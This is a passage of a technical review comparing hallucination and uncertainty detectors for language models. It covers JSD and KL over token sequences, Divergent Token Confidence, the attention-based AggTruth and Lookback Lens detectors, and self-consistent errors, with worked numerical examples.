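The difference comes from the weights. JSD is the amount of information that an answer carries about which model wrote it, and this information follows a chain rule. The total is what the first token reveals, plus what the second token reveals to someone who already knows the first, and so on. After the first token, however, the two models are no longer equally likely to be the writer. If they give the text so far the probabilities P(text) and Q(text), the first model's weight is now

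w = P(text) / (P(text) + Q(text))

and the second model's is 1 − w. To get the JSD between whole answers, one computes each token's JSD with these updated weights, averages it over all the texts that could have come before, and adds up the averages.

Suppose two models each write two words, and each word is "yes" or "no". At both positions, the first model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, whatever the previous word was. With equal weights, the JSD is 0.531 bits at each position, so the sum is 1.062 bits, which is above the 1-bit limit. The first word gives 0.531 bits of information about which model is writing. After it, the model more likely to write that word has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and with these weights the JSD at the second position is only 0.211 bits. The JSD between the whole answers is therefore 0.742 bits. As the answers get longer, it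 approaches 1 bit because there is less left to learn about which model is writing, while the plain sum grows by 0.531 bits with every word.

Even when the weights are updated after each word, the token scores for a single answer can add up to more than 1 bit. In a three-word version of the example, the answer "yes no yes" gives 0.531 + 0.211 + 0.531 = 1.273 bits, because the "no" cancels the evidence from the first "yes" and makes the weights equal again. Only the average of this sum over all possible answers, which is the whole-answer JSD, has to stay below 1 bit. A detector usually scores just one answer and keeps the weights equal throughout, so its sum differs from the whole-answer JSD.

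The whole-answer JSD in this calculation also treats every wording as a separate outcome. Grouping the answers into meaning classes can lower it but never raise it. Two models that always give the same answer, but never in the same words, have a JSD of 1 bit over wordings and zero over meanings.

KL divergence is simpler. It involves no averaged distribution, so there are no weights to update, and the expected token values do add up:

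D(P‖Q) for whole answers = Σₜ E[D(Pₜ‖Qₜ)]

Here Pₜ and Qₜ are the next-token distributions at position t, and E is the average over answers sampled from P. In the two-word example, each position contributes 2.536 bits, and the KL divergence between the whole answers is 5.07 bits. For an answer sampled from P, the sum of the token KL divergences is an unbiased estimate of the whole-answer KL divergence, although the sum for a single answer can be far from the average. However, the sum has no upper limit and keeps growing with length.

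A score that breaks the chain rule may still detect errors well. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared two ways of combining an ensemble for translation and speech recognition. The first averages the probabilities that the models give to whole sequences, so a model that gave the text so far a low probability has little weight in predicting the next token. The second averages the next-token distributions with equal weights at every step. Equal weights gave slightly better predictions and more robust uncertainty estimates. The sum of token JSDs may therefore be a useful score, but its value can't be read as a divergence between answers, so a threshold chosen for whole-answer JSD doesn't apply to it.

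### Adding up log probabilities

Many uncertainty scores need no second distribution, because they use only the probability pₜ that the model gave to each token it wrote. The sum of the logarithms, Σ log pₜ, is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. This sum penalises length because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a long answer can be improbable even if the model was nearly sure of every token.

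The usual remedy is to average the logarithms, which gives the length-normalised likelihood:

exp((1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If all 300 tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of 0.049 but a length-normalised likelihood of 0.99. If an answer has four tokens with a probability of 1 and one with 0.1, its probability is 0.1 and its length-normalised likelihood is 0.63. The long answer therefore looks less reliable by unnormalised probability, while the short one looks less reliable after normalisation. The sum and mean of JSD differ in the same way. A single doubtful token lowers the arithmetic mean of the probabilities even less, to 0.82 for the short answer.

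Normalising by length removes length from the score, but length may be informative. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, used the number of tokens alone to detect wrong answers in 80 combinations of model and question set. The median AUROC was 0.562, which is a weak signal, but a summed score includes it automatically. If summing outperforms averaging, the improvement may therefore come from length, so any rule whose score grows with length needs the number of tokens as a baseline.

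### The count hidden in a product

Length also affects rules that combine the scores of only some tokens. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took this effect as the starting point for a new detector. They examined UQAC, a 2025 method for answers that come with written reasoning. UQAC starts from the final answer and follows the model's attention weights back to the reasoning tokens that influenced it. It then multiplies the probabilities of those tokens. The product falls when the selected tokens are improbable, but also when more of them are selected.

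To separate the two effects, the team kept UQAC's selected tokens but replaced their probabilities. One version gave each selected token the mean probability of all tokens in the same response. The other gave each selected token a constant, shared by all of a model's responses to a set of problems. With a constant of 0.95, for instance, 10 selected tokens give a confidence of 0.60 and 40 give 0.13, whatever their actual probabilities.

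Both replacements generally lowered the ECE across Qwen2.5 model sizes. In the main experiments, which covered more models, the first replacement cut UQAC's average ECE from 30.8 to 23.6 percentage points and raised its AUROC from 61.6% to 66.7%. The probabilities of the individual tokens seem to have added more noise than information. Most of UQAC's information about errors apparently came from the number of tokens it selected.

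### Divergent Token Confidence

If a count is enough, one can choose which tokens to count by a more direct sign of trouble. Li, Liu and colleagues' method, Divergent Token Confidence, counts the tokens at which two models strongly disagree.

1. A model writes its reasoning and a final answer.
2. Two models read this text and give a next-token distribution at every position. Neither writes anything new. If the distributions of the original model are accessible, it is one of the two, and the other is a smaller model from the same family. Otherwise, both are outside models.
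3. A token counts as divergent if the JSD between the two distributions exceeds a threshold θ.
4. A fixed formula converts the number of divergent tokens, m, into a confidence.

The researchers set the threshold for each model family using 100 training problems and the family's smallest model. The thresholds were 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma3, so each family needs its own. These values must be in bits, since JSD in natural units can't exceed 0.693. The two models must disagree strongly to reach them. If only two tokens are possible, a JSD of 0.50 requires one model to give the first token a probability of about 0.89 and the other to give it 0.11. A JSD of 0.85 requires about 0.98 and 0.02.

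The simplest formula is linear. Confidence is 0.95 when there are no divergent tokens, falls by 0.09 with each one, and stays at 0.05 from the tenth onwards:

confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m for m < 10, and 0.05 otherwise

Three divergent tokens therefore give 0.68. A second formula raises the mean token probability of the response to the power m + 4, where m is the number of divergent tokens. If the mean is 0.95, the confidence is 0.81 with no divergent tokens, 0.70 with three and 0.49 with ten. This formula keeps some information about the model's certainty, so two responses with the same count can get different scores.

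Eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered four sets of mathematics questions. The table gives percentages averaged over the 32 combinations of model and question set. A response is right if its final answer matches the reference.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 39.3 | 73.8 |
| Mean token probability | 42.4 | 72.7 |
| One minus mean token entropy | 32.7 | 73.2 |
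| Confidence stated by the model | 35.0 | 73.5 |
| UQAC | 30.8 | 61.6 |
| Count of divergent tokens, linear | 13.0 | 75.3 |
| Count combined with mean probability | 13.2 | 80.8 |
| Reward model trained to judge reasoning | 18.1 | 90.4 |

The count has less than half the calibration error of any score based on the whole sequence, but it ranks answers only slightly better. Combining it with the mean probability adds another 5.5 points of AUROC, so the two measures detect partly different errors. The reward model ranks answers far better than either, so the text contains much evidence of error that the count misses. Unlike the count, the reward model had to be trained on labelled reasoning.

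The comparison also included BaseCal, which averages the probabilities that a model's base version, before post-training, gives to the tokens of the response. BaseCal had an ECE of 39.0 and an AUROC of 61.8, so using a second model does not by itself explain the results of the count. However, BaseCal and the count use different second models as well as different rules.

The team also tried replacing JSD with KL divergence, in both directions. KL needed higher thresholds, and the best threshold varied more from model to model. This is a practical argument for JSD's upper limit. JSD stops rising once two models disagree almost completely, but that doesn't matter when the only question is whether they strongly disagree.

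### Where the count ranks badly

The results reverse between easy and hard problems, which the average AUROC doesn't show. The next table averages the results over the eight models for each problem set.

| Problem set | Answers correct | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, count | AUROC, count and mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| AMC23 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
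| AIME24 | 22.4 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| AIME25 | 19.2 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 83.3 |

The count had a higher AUROC than length-normalised likelihood in 15 of 16 comparisons on the two easier sets, but a lower one in 15 of 16 on the two harder sets. The linear formula is a likely cause, because it gives a confidence of 0.05 to every response with ten or more divergent tokens. A response with 11 therefore gets the same score as one with 40. Long solutions to hard problems probably pass ten often, whether right or wrong. The second formula has no such floor, and it did not lose accuracy on the hard sets.

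When the original model's probabilities are hidden, the alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on four sets of competition problems, and computed the count by running two Qwen2.5 models on the same solutions. The stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 40.2 against 13.7 for the linear count. But it was much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 83.7 against 67.3.

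The count did worst, and worse than chance, when Qwen3-30B-A3B was prompted to give its two best candidate answers and a probability for each. The count's AUROC was 44.3 on AIME24 and 49.0 on AIME25, compared with 88.2 and 88.7 for the model's stated probabilities. An AUROC below 50 means that right answers tend to have more divergent tokens than wrong ones. The paper does not explain this, but one possibility is that weighing a second candidate adds text that the two readers predict differently, even if the first candidate is correct.

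Raising the stated confidence to the power m + 4 works better than replacing it with the count. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with the plain request for a confidence, this lowered the average ECE from 40.2 to 6.7 but hardly changed the AUROC, which suggests that the count contributed little to the ranking. Using the same power for every answer would also lower exaggerated confidences without changing their order, and the results don't show how much of the improvement that alone would achieve.

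### Is the count only a measure of length?

Longer reasoning gives two models more chances to disagree. It is also wrong more often, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. The count could therefore predict errors only because it rises with length. To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues divided the count by the number of reasoning tokens. They used Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH-500 and second models of four sizes.

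Accuracy fell from 97–99% for solutions with no divergent tokens to 24–29% for those with 11 or more. When the count was divided by the number of tokens in the solution, accuracy fell from 97–99% in the lowest tenth of solutions to 45–54% in the highest tenth. The rate of disagreement therefore also predicts errors, so the count is not just a proxy for length.

The test doesn't show how much of the count's advantage comes from length. The decline is smaller after dividing by length, but the groups are not comparable, because "11 or more" may cover a smaller and more extreme share of solutions than the highest tenth. The correlations, −0.985 for the count and −0.937 for the rate, are so strong partly because they use group averages, which cancel out most of the variation between individual solutions. A direct test would compare solutions of equal length, or report the AUROC of length alone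 on the same problems.

The choice of rule is also untested, because the experiments compare the count with probabilities, entropies and stated confidences but not with the sum, mean or maximum of the same JSDs. Divergent Token Confidence differs from likelihood in three ways: it uses a second model for comparison, removes small differences with a threshold, and converts the result into a confidence with a formula. The improvement could come from any of these. In the invented examples at the start of this section, the mean and the count both rank the second answer above the first, so the mean JSD might provide part of the improvement on its own.

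### Test sets that are half wrong

Following the earlier work on UQAC, the team computed expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This sets the accuracy to 50%, which can change ECE a great deal but does not systematically change AUROC.

Qwen2.5-32B answered 82.4% of MATH-500 problems correctly, and its mean token probability had a reported ECE of 45.4 on a balanced sample, in which half the answers were correct. If the score was too high in every bin, it must have averaged about 0.95, which is 45 points above the balanced sample's accuracy but only 13 points above the model's real accuracy. Balancing therefore makes any confident score look much worse calibrated on problems that the model usually solves.

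On hard problems, the error runs in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. The same model solved 12.2% of AIME25, and its mean token probability had a reported ECE of 44.7. By the same reasoning, its average confidence was again about 0.95, more than 80 points above its accuracy.

A balanced sample also favours formulas that pull high confidences towards the middle, since a score of 0.5 for every answer would have an ECE of zero. The linear formula covers a range centred on 0.5. The average ECE of 13.0 is a fair comparison between scores under these conditions, but it doesn't predict how far the confidence would be from the actual accuracy in use. For a model that is usually right, a confidence of 0.68 after three disagreements may well be too low.

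### The shape of the distribution

A mean also discards information about how the token values are distributed. Villani and colleagues studied this using the entropy of one model's next-token distributions instead of JSD. They collected up to 500 answers for each combination of ten models and eight question sets. A language model labeled an answer as a hallucination if it was inconsistent with the reference. They compared the token entropies in correct answers with those in hallucinated ones.

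They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of the tokens in right answers have an entropy below some value, and only 60% of those in hallucinated answers do, the gap at that value is 0.10. The median distance in the study was 0.10, and the difference between the distributions was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 combinations. After the team subtracted the means, the difference was significant in all 80. They concluded that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond its mean.

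Subtracting the means removes one difference between the groups, yet oddly it makes more of the comparisons significant. The subtraction itself may partly explain this. Suppose every token has an entropy of either 0 or 1, and 10% of the tokens in right answers and 12% of those in hallucinated answers have an entropy of 1. The distance is 0.02. Subtracting each group's mean moves the zeros to −0.10 and −0.12. The distance rises to 0.88, because 88% of the tokens from hallucinated answers now lie just below all the tokens from right ones. Real entropies vary more smoothly, but many are close to 0, so the same effect could contribute to the result.

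The more useful test is whether shape improves detection. The team's Calibrated Entropy Score combines two of the rules compared above, the mean and the maximum:

score = √(F(mean entropy) · F(maximum entropy))

F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set with entropy of at most x. If an answer's mean entropy is at the 60th percentile of the reference tokens and its maximum is at the 99th, the score is 0.77. If the maximum is at the 80th percentile instead, the score is 0.69. The score can therefore distinguish between answers with the same mean.

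Using the maximum token score makes the answer's score depend on length again. The highest of five independent draws from the reference set is at the 83rd percentile on average, and the highest of 300 is above the 99th. A long correct answer therefore scores higher on average than a short one, even if its tokens come from the same distribution.

The combined score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the mean entropy alone. It had the highest AUROC of the seven single-run methods in 43 of the 80 combinations, so the improvement is fairly common but very small. Villani and colleagues also tried 44 ways of combining the mean, median, maximum and quartiles, and the one they had chosen ranked best on average.

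These AUROCs come from the same answers that supplied the reference set. This probably made little difference, because a version that built the reference from all answers, without using the labels, did just as well. The score also becomes less reliable for answers of fewer than ten tokens. This seriously limits its use on short factual questions, where the whole answer may be a single wrong name.

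## Attention to the source text: summed weight against divergence

Most of the scores above use a model's predicted probabilities. When a model answers from a supplied passage, its attention weights are another possible clue because they show which earlier tokens it draws on as it writes. Researchers use them to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements the passage contradicts or does not support. ReDeEP, for example, uses attention for one of its two scores. AggTruth, a 2025 detector, is the most useful case here because its developers tested summed attention and Jensen-Shannon distance on the same answers.

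### Heads and weights

Each attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. When the model processes token i, a head gives a score to every token j up to that point, and softmax turns the scores into weights pᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then outputs a weighted sum,

oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a list of numbers that the head computes from token j. One head may put most of its weight on the previous token while another looks for a name in the passage.

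*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that contextual hallucinations depend on how much a model attends to the context compared with its own new text. For each attention head, the detector divides the average weight on a context token by the sum of that average and the average weight on a newly written token. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a 100-token context and 0.2 on 10 new tokens, the averages are 0.008 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.29. A classifier then combines the ratios from all the heads.

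### Four summaries of the same weights

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, look only at the passage and ignore the instructions and the question. For every token the model writes, they reduce each head's weights on the passage to one number. They tried four ways of doing this:

- Sum adds up the weights. It assumes that a model is more factual when it attends more to the passage.
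- Cosine similarity measures how closely a head's pattern of weights matches those of the other heads in its layer, on average. Matys and colleagues expected heads to become more alike when the model lacks a clear focus.
- Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention.
- Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far a head's weights are from the average weights of all heads in its layer.

Entropy and Jensen-Shannon distance need weights that add up to one, but a head also attends to text outside the passage, so for these two variants Matys and colleagues add the leftover attention as an extra outcome. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 on two passage tokens become (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). They chose not to rescale the first two numbers to total one, because that would discard how much attention the passage received.

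For head h, with weights aₕ, and a layer average ā over its H heads, the last variant is

distance(h) = √JSD(aₕ, ā), where ā = (1/H) Σₕ aₕ

The variant called "JS-Div" in the paper is actually the square root of the divergence, computed with natural logarithms. It also averages twice, as MUSE does.

### What the sum and the distance can detect

Suppose a layer has two heads and the passage has two sentences, and we treat each sentence as one outcome. The table gives the values for each head.

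| Attention to the passage | Sum | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 each, on different sentences | 0.8 | 0.415 |
| 0.8 each, on the same sentence | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 each, on different sentences | 0.1 | 0.147 |
| 0.1 each, on the same sentence | 0.1 | 0 |

In the first row, the heads have weights of (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), and the layer average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The sum and the distance are both high. In the last row, the heads put very little weight on the passage, in the same pattern, so the sum is low and the distance is zero. The sum can't distinguish the first two rows. The second and fourth rows have the same distance, although the heads put eight times as much weight on the passage in the second.

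The distance still depends partly on how much attention the passage gets. It falls from 0.415 in the first row to 0.147 in the third, even though the heads attend to different sentences in both. The drop occurs because both heads give similar weight to the leftover outcome, and that weight is much larger in the third row. If the passage weights were rescaled to total one, the distance would be 0.465 in both rows.

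Matys and colleagues found that, for most models and datasets, both the sum and the distance were higher on average in supported text than in hallucinated text. A high Jensen-Shannon distance is therefore a good sign here, unlike a high JSD between two models' answers, which is a warning. The higher distance may partly reflect the amount of attention. If heads give more weight to the passage when the text is supported, the distance tends to rise too, as it does from the third row to the first.

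### Training the detector

Matys and colleagues collected answers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a compressed version of Gemma-2-9B. For question answering, they used 1,535 examples from Natural Questions and 896 from HotpotQA. For summarization, they used 1,000 news articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

GPT-4o labelled the hallucinated tokens. In a check of 75 samples, its labels and a human expert's had a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models answered truthfully between 55% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

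The detector scores each answer in overlapping windows of eight tokens, averaging each head's values over the window. A window counts as hallucinated if any of its tokens is hallucinated. A logistic regression then predicts this label from the averages, one per head.

Matys and colleagues also proposed using the passage's share of all the text so far as a feature, because the summed attention to the passage falls as the answer grows. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a 100-token passage receives 0.5 of it when the text has 200 tokens but 0.25 when it has 400.

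Many heads carry overlapping information, so the researchers tried four ways of selecting a subset. The first keeps the heads whose values correlate most strongly with the label. The second adds a column of random numbers to the data and keeps only the heads that contribute more to the classifier's predictions than this column does. The third uses lasso, a penalty that sets the weights of less useful heads to zero. The fourth keeps the heads whose median value differs most between hallucinated and supported text.

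Each detector was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. Detectors trained on Natural Questions were tested on the same task, question answering, with HotpotQA, and on a different task, summarization, with CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Detectors trained on CNN/Daily Mail were tested on the same task with XSum and on a different task with the two question-answering datasets.

### Neither variant wins

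The table averages the AUROCs that Matys and colleagues report for the best configuration of each variant. The columns for individual models include all six tests.

| Variant | Same task | Different task | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.724 | 0.680 | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.662 | 0.663 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.720 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.679 | 0.661 |
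| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.675 | 0.702 | 0.737 | 0.665 | 0.656 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.703 | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.634 | 0.665 |

Sum and Jensen-Shannon distance both average an AUROC of 0.695 over all 24 tests. The distance scores higher in 14 tests and Sum in nine, with one tie. Sum leads by 0.004 on one task, and the distance leads by 0.003 on another. The choice of language model matters far more, since Sum's average varies by 0.09 between models. Which variant leads also depends on the model, with Sum ahead by 0.023 on Llama-2 and the distance ahead by 0.017 on Phi-3.5.

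The choice of heads can matter more than the choice between the two variants. A Llama-2 detector trained on question answering and using Sum with all heads had an AUROC of 0.582 on XSum, and keeping about half the heads raised it to 0.670. In other cases, selecting heads often made little difference. Each variant's best configuration was chosen by its results on the test sets, so all the averages in the table are somewhat optimistic, and small differences between them could come from that choice alone.

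Matys and colleagues recommend Sum as the default. They say it has the lowest overall gap, which is the average percentage by which a variant falls short of the best AUROC on each test. But the gaps they list for the best configurations average 4.2% for Sum and 4.1% for Jensen-Shannon distance, so these figures don't support a preference. Their stronger reasons are that Sum is the fastest variant to compute and the easiest to explain.

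Like the distance, cosine similarity compares heads with each other, but it ignores how much attention the passage receives, and its results are weak. If disagreement between heads were the main signal, the two measures would probably perform about equally well. The distance may therefore work partly because its leftover outcome captures the same information as Sum. Testing this would require computing the distance on rescaled passage weights, or checking whether a classifier with both the distance and Sum outperforms one with Sum alone, but the paper reports neither test.

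Later work suggests that any such summary loses information. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats tokens as points in a network linked by attention and trains a model on the whole network. This model outperformed Lookback Lens by significant margins on question answering and summarization. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* argues that coarse summaries miss rapid local changes in attention as the model writes. Averaging over eight tokens, as AggTruth does, would smooth out many of these changes.

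### Transfer to new data

On Llama-2, AggTruth's advantage over Lookback Lens depended on the training data. Both detectors did reasonably well when trained on question answering. When trained on summarization, Lookback Lens scored near chance on the two question sets, with AUROCs of 0.523 and 0.521, while AggTruth's Sum scored 0.724 and 0.660. Matys and colleagues suspect that Lookback Lens is less robust because it counts attention to the entire prompt, including instructions that vary between tasks.

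Classifiers trained on the model's internal states transferred even worse in some cases. With Gemma-2, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out summaries from its training dataset and 0.316 on HotpotQA, far worse than chance.

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, also found that Lookback Lens transfers badly. They ran Qwen3-8B on existing answers from six sources, including medical, financial and general questions. Their version of Lookback Lens averages the ratios of at most ten heads, chosen using one source. Its mean AUROC was 0.66 on the source used to choose the heads and 0.51 on the other five. They did not test AggTruth, but it also needs labelled data to learn which heads to use.

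Volodichev and colleagues' main contribution is an efficient way to compute attention statistics, which favours Sum. Fast implementations of attention process the text in blocks and never store the full table of weights, which Matys and colleagues list as an obstacle for AggTruth. Volodichev and colleagues show that a program can accumulate a head's total weight on the prompt, or the entropy of its weights, during the normal computation. Computing these and the other statistics needed by five published detectors added 16% to Qwen3-8B's processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

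The Jensen-Shannon distance is harder to compute this way because it compares a head's weight on every passage token with the average over all heads. This requires the final weights of the whole layer at once, so a program would have to store or recompute them.

### Divergence from an even spread

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, compares each head with a fixed reference instead of with other heads. The reference, U, spreads attention evenly over all T tokens in the text so far. The KL divergence from it is

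D(P‖U) = log T − H(P)

so, for a text of a given length, it is high when entropy is low. A head that attends to a single token reaches the maximum, log T. The method averages this value over the answer for each head, and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty predicts whether the answer is correct.

This measure depends on how concentrated attention is, not on where it goes. In the two-sentence example, with the rest of the text as a third token, a head with weights of (0.8, 0, 0.2) has a KL divergence of 0.86 bits. A head with weights of (0.1, 0, 0.9) has a higher divergence, 1.12 bits, because its attention is more concentrated, even though most of it goes to text outside the passage. The first head's score would be the same if it attended to the other sentence instead.

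van Dijk tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Only HotpotQA came with supporting text, so the other three datasets test general correctness instead of faithfulness to a passage.

| Dataset | AUROC, lowest model | AUROC, highest model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| HotpotQA | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 |

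These figures are higher than AggTruth's, but the tests are easier in one respect because van Dijk trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset. He also scored whole answers instead of eight-token windows. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, although the semantic entropy figure comes from another paper. The selected heads varied widely, and none was selected on all four datasets, so the results may not carry over to new data.

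Text length may explain part of the signal, because log T grows with the text. A head that divides its attention evenly among ten tokens has a divergence of 2.3 nats in a 100-token text and 4.6 nats in a 1,000-token text. Van Dijk checked whether answer length alone predicts correctness on TriviaQA and found an AUROC of 0.36, which he describes as a weak reverse correlation. Reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of 0.64, so length is informative, though much less so than the full method.

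The direction of the effect is also unclear. Van Dijk suggests that a model that lacks knowledge should spread its attention widely, but also that hallucinations may come from strong attention to misleading tokens. The data fit the second idea better, because extreme divergence was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. About 73% of the words with the most extreme values were named entities. He cautions that no simple rule links high divergence in a particular head to a wrong answer.

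Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, associate hallucinations with diffuse attention to earlier tokens, which should lower the divergence from an even spread. They also report too much reliance on self-attention. If this means that tokens give too much weight to themselves, it would raise the divergence. Both patterns could occur in the same answer, in different heads. In clinical summaries, *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) found that concentrated attention to the source was a sign of accuracy. Concentrated attention can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on which tokens receive it.

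### Attention weights are not predictions

Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the formulas for entropy, KL divergence and JSD all work on them. But a weight only sets how much a token's value vⱼ counts in the weighted sum, so a weight of 0.8 on a sentence is not the model's estimate of the probability that the sentence is true or relevant. If a head gives 0.8 to a token whose vⱼ is 0.01 and 0.2 to one whose vⱼ is 5, the output is 0.008 + 1, and nearly all of it comes from the token with the smaller weight. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, also receive a large share of attention whatever their content.

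JSD between two models' answer distributions is the amount of information that an answer gives about which model produced it. A similar quantity for attention heads would require picking a head at random and drawing a token according to its weights, but the model makes no such draw and uses all the weights of all the heads at once. None of these attention measures therefore has the information-theoretic meaning of JSD over answers, and the split into uncertainty within and between models has no counterpart for attention.

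Two attention heads can have different weights without conflicting. If one attends to the name of a city in the passage while another tracks the grammar, their Jensen-Shannon distance is high, but the answer may well be right.

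## Wrong answers with low divergence

A detector that flags answers with high JSD misses false answers on which the predictions agree. In the simplest example, Case C, two models both assign probability 0.99 to the false answer. How much this matters depends on how often real models make such errors and whether comparison with another model would reveal them.

### The argument from identical predictions

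JSD depends only on the predicted probabilities, so its value in case C would be the same if the shared answer were true. As Yu and colleagues note, it is zero exactly when all the models assign the same probabilities to the meaning classes. If the predictions for a true answer and a false one are identical, no score computed from the predictions alone can separate them, whatever weights or threshold it uses.

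Low JSD can still be evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers have low JSD less often than right ones. Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly, and 90% of its correct answers fall below the JSD threshold. The table shows how the strength of this evidence depends on the share of wrong answers that also fall below the threshold.

| Wrong answers below the threshold | Accepted answers that are right |
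|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 70% |

In the last row, an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than any other answer.

JSD between prompts is low for errors that a model makes under every wording, and JSD between models is low for errors that the models share. Most studies of confident errors use a simpler test, sampling one model repeatedly with the same prompt. If the same error appears in every sample, the model's distribution is concentrated on it, which makes a low JSD between prompts more likely but does not show what a second model would answer.

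### Errors that one model repeats

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, sampled several answers to each question and looked at the questions where all the answers had the same meaning. They write that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong. Readers can check this against the paper's results, because semantic entropy is zero for every unanimous answer and so cannot rank them. Its AUROC is therefore exactly 50%, and the area under its precision-recall curve equals the share of unanimous answers that are right. Subtracting that area from 100% gives the share that are wrong.

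| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that are wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 24.9% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23.0% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14.1% | 65.8% |

"Nearly half" is therefore accurate for only one of the four settings. But even in the setting with the lowest error rate, about one in seven of the answers that an agreement-based detector would accept are wrong, which is still a high rate.

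The last column shows the score that Ma and colleagues propose instead, which averages the raw scores that the model computes before softmax over the tokens it wrote. They treat high raw scores as a sign that the model knows the subject. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so (5, 3) and (2, 0) both give probabilities of (0.88, 0.12). The raw scores therefore contain information that the probabilities lack, and the argument from identical predictions does not rule out this method. However, its improvement over chance is modest. Ma and colleagues also concede that training does not directly control the overall level of the raw scores, so the link between that level and knowledge is only a side effect.

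In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer at temperature zero and in all 15 random samples. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

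Some self-consistent errors may come from the sampling temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and the right answer, "Canberra", 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all 15 samples are "Sydney" is 21%. At 0.5, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples are "Sydney" rises to 83%. An error can therefore count as self-consistent even when the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.1.

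Tan and colleagues tested how well detectors find these errors by building pairs of test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In each pair, the wrong answers in one set were all self-consistent errors, and those in the other were all errors that varied. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
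|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Mean log probability of the tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their agreement between samples, so semantic entropy was bound to fail on them. Its score falls below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples and so look more uncertain than the selected errors. The other three detectors do not measure agreement between samples, so their drops in performance are better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect.

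*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with three samples per question that differed only in the random seed. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. It counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three answers contained the right one, and as a recurring hallucination if at least two of the three wrong answers also matched. For example, a model might say three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when his sport is football.

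Darshan and colleagues scored each question by how much the model's answers disagreed, without using JSD. Over 12 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.55 for recurring errors and between 0.80 and 0.96 for errors that varied. They warn that this contrast is partly circular, because almost the same statistic defines the groups and scores them. With three answers, the share of pairs that differ is normally 0 if all the answers match, 2/3 if two match and 1 if none do. An error counts as varying only if no two answers match, so every varying error automatically gets the highest score.

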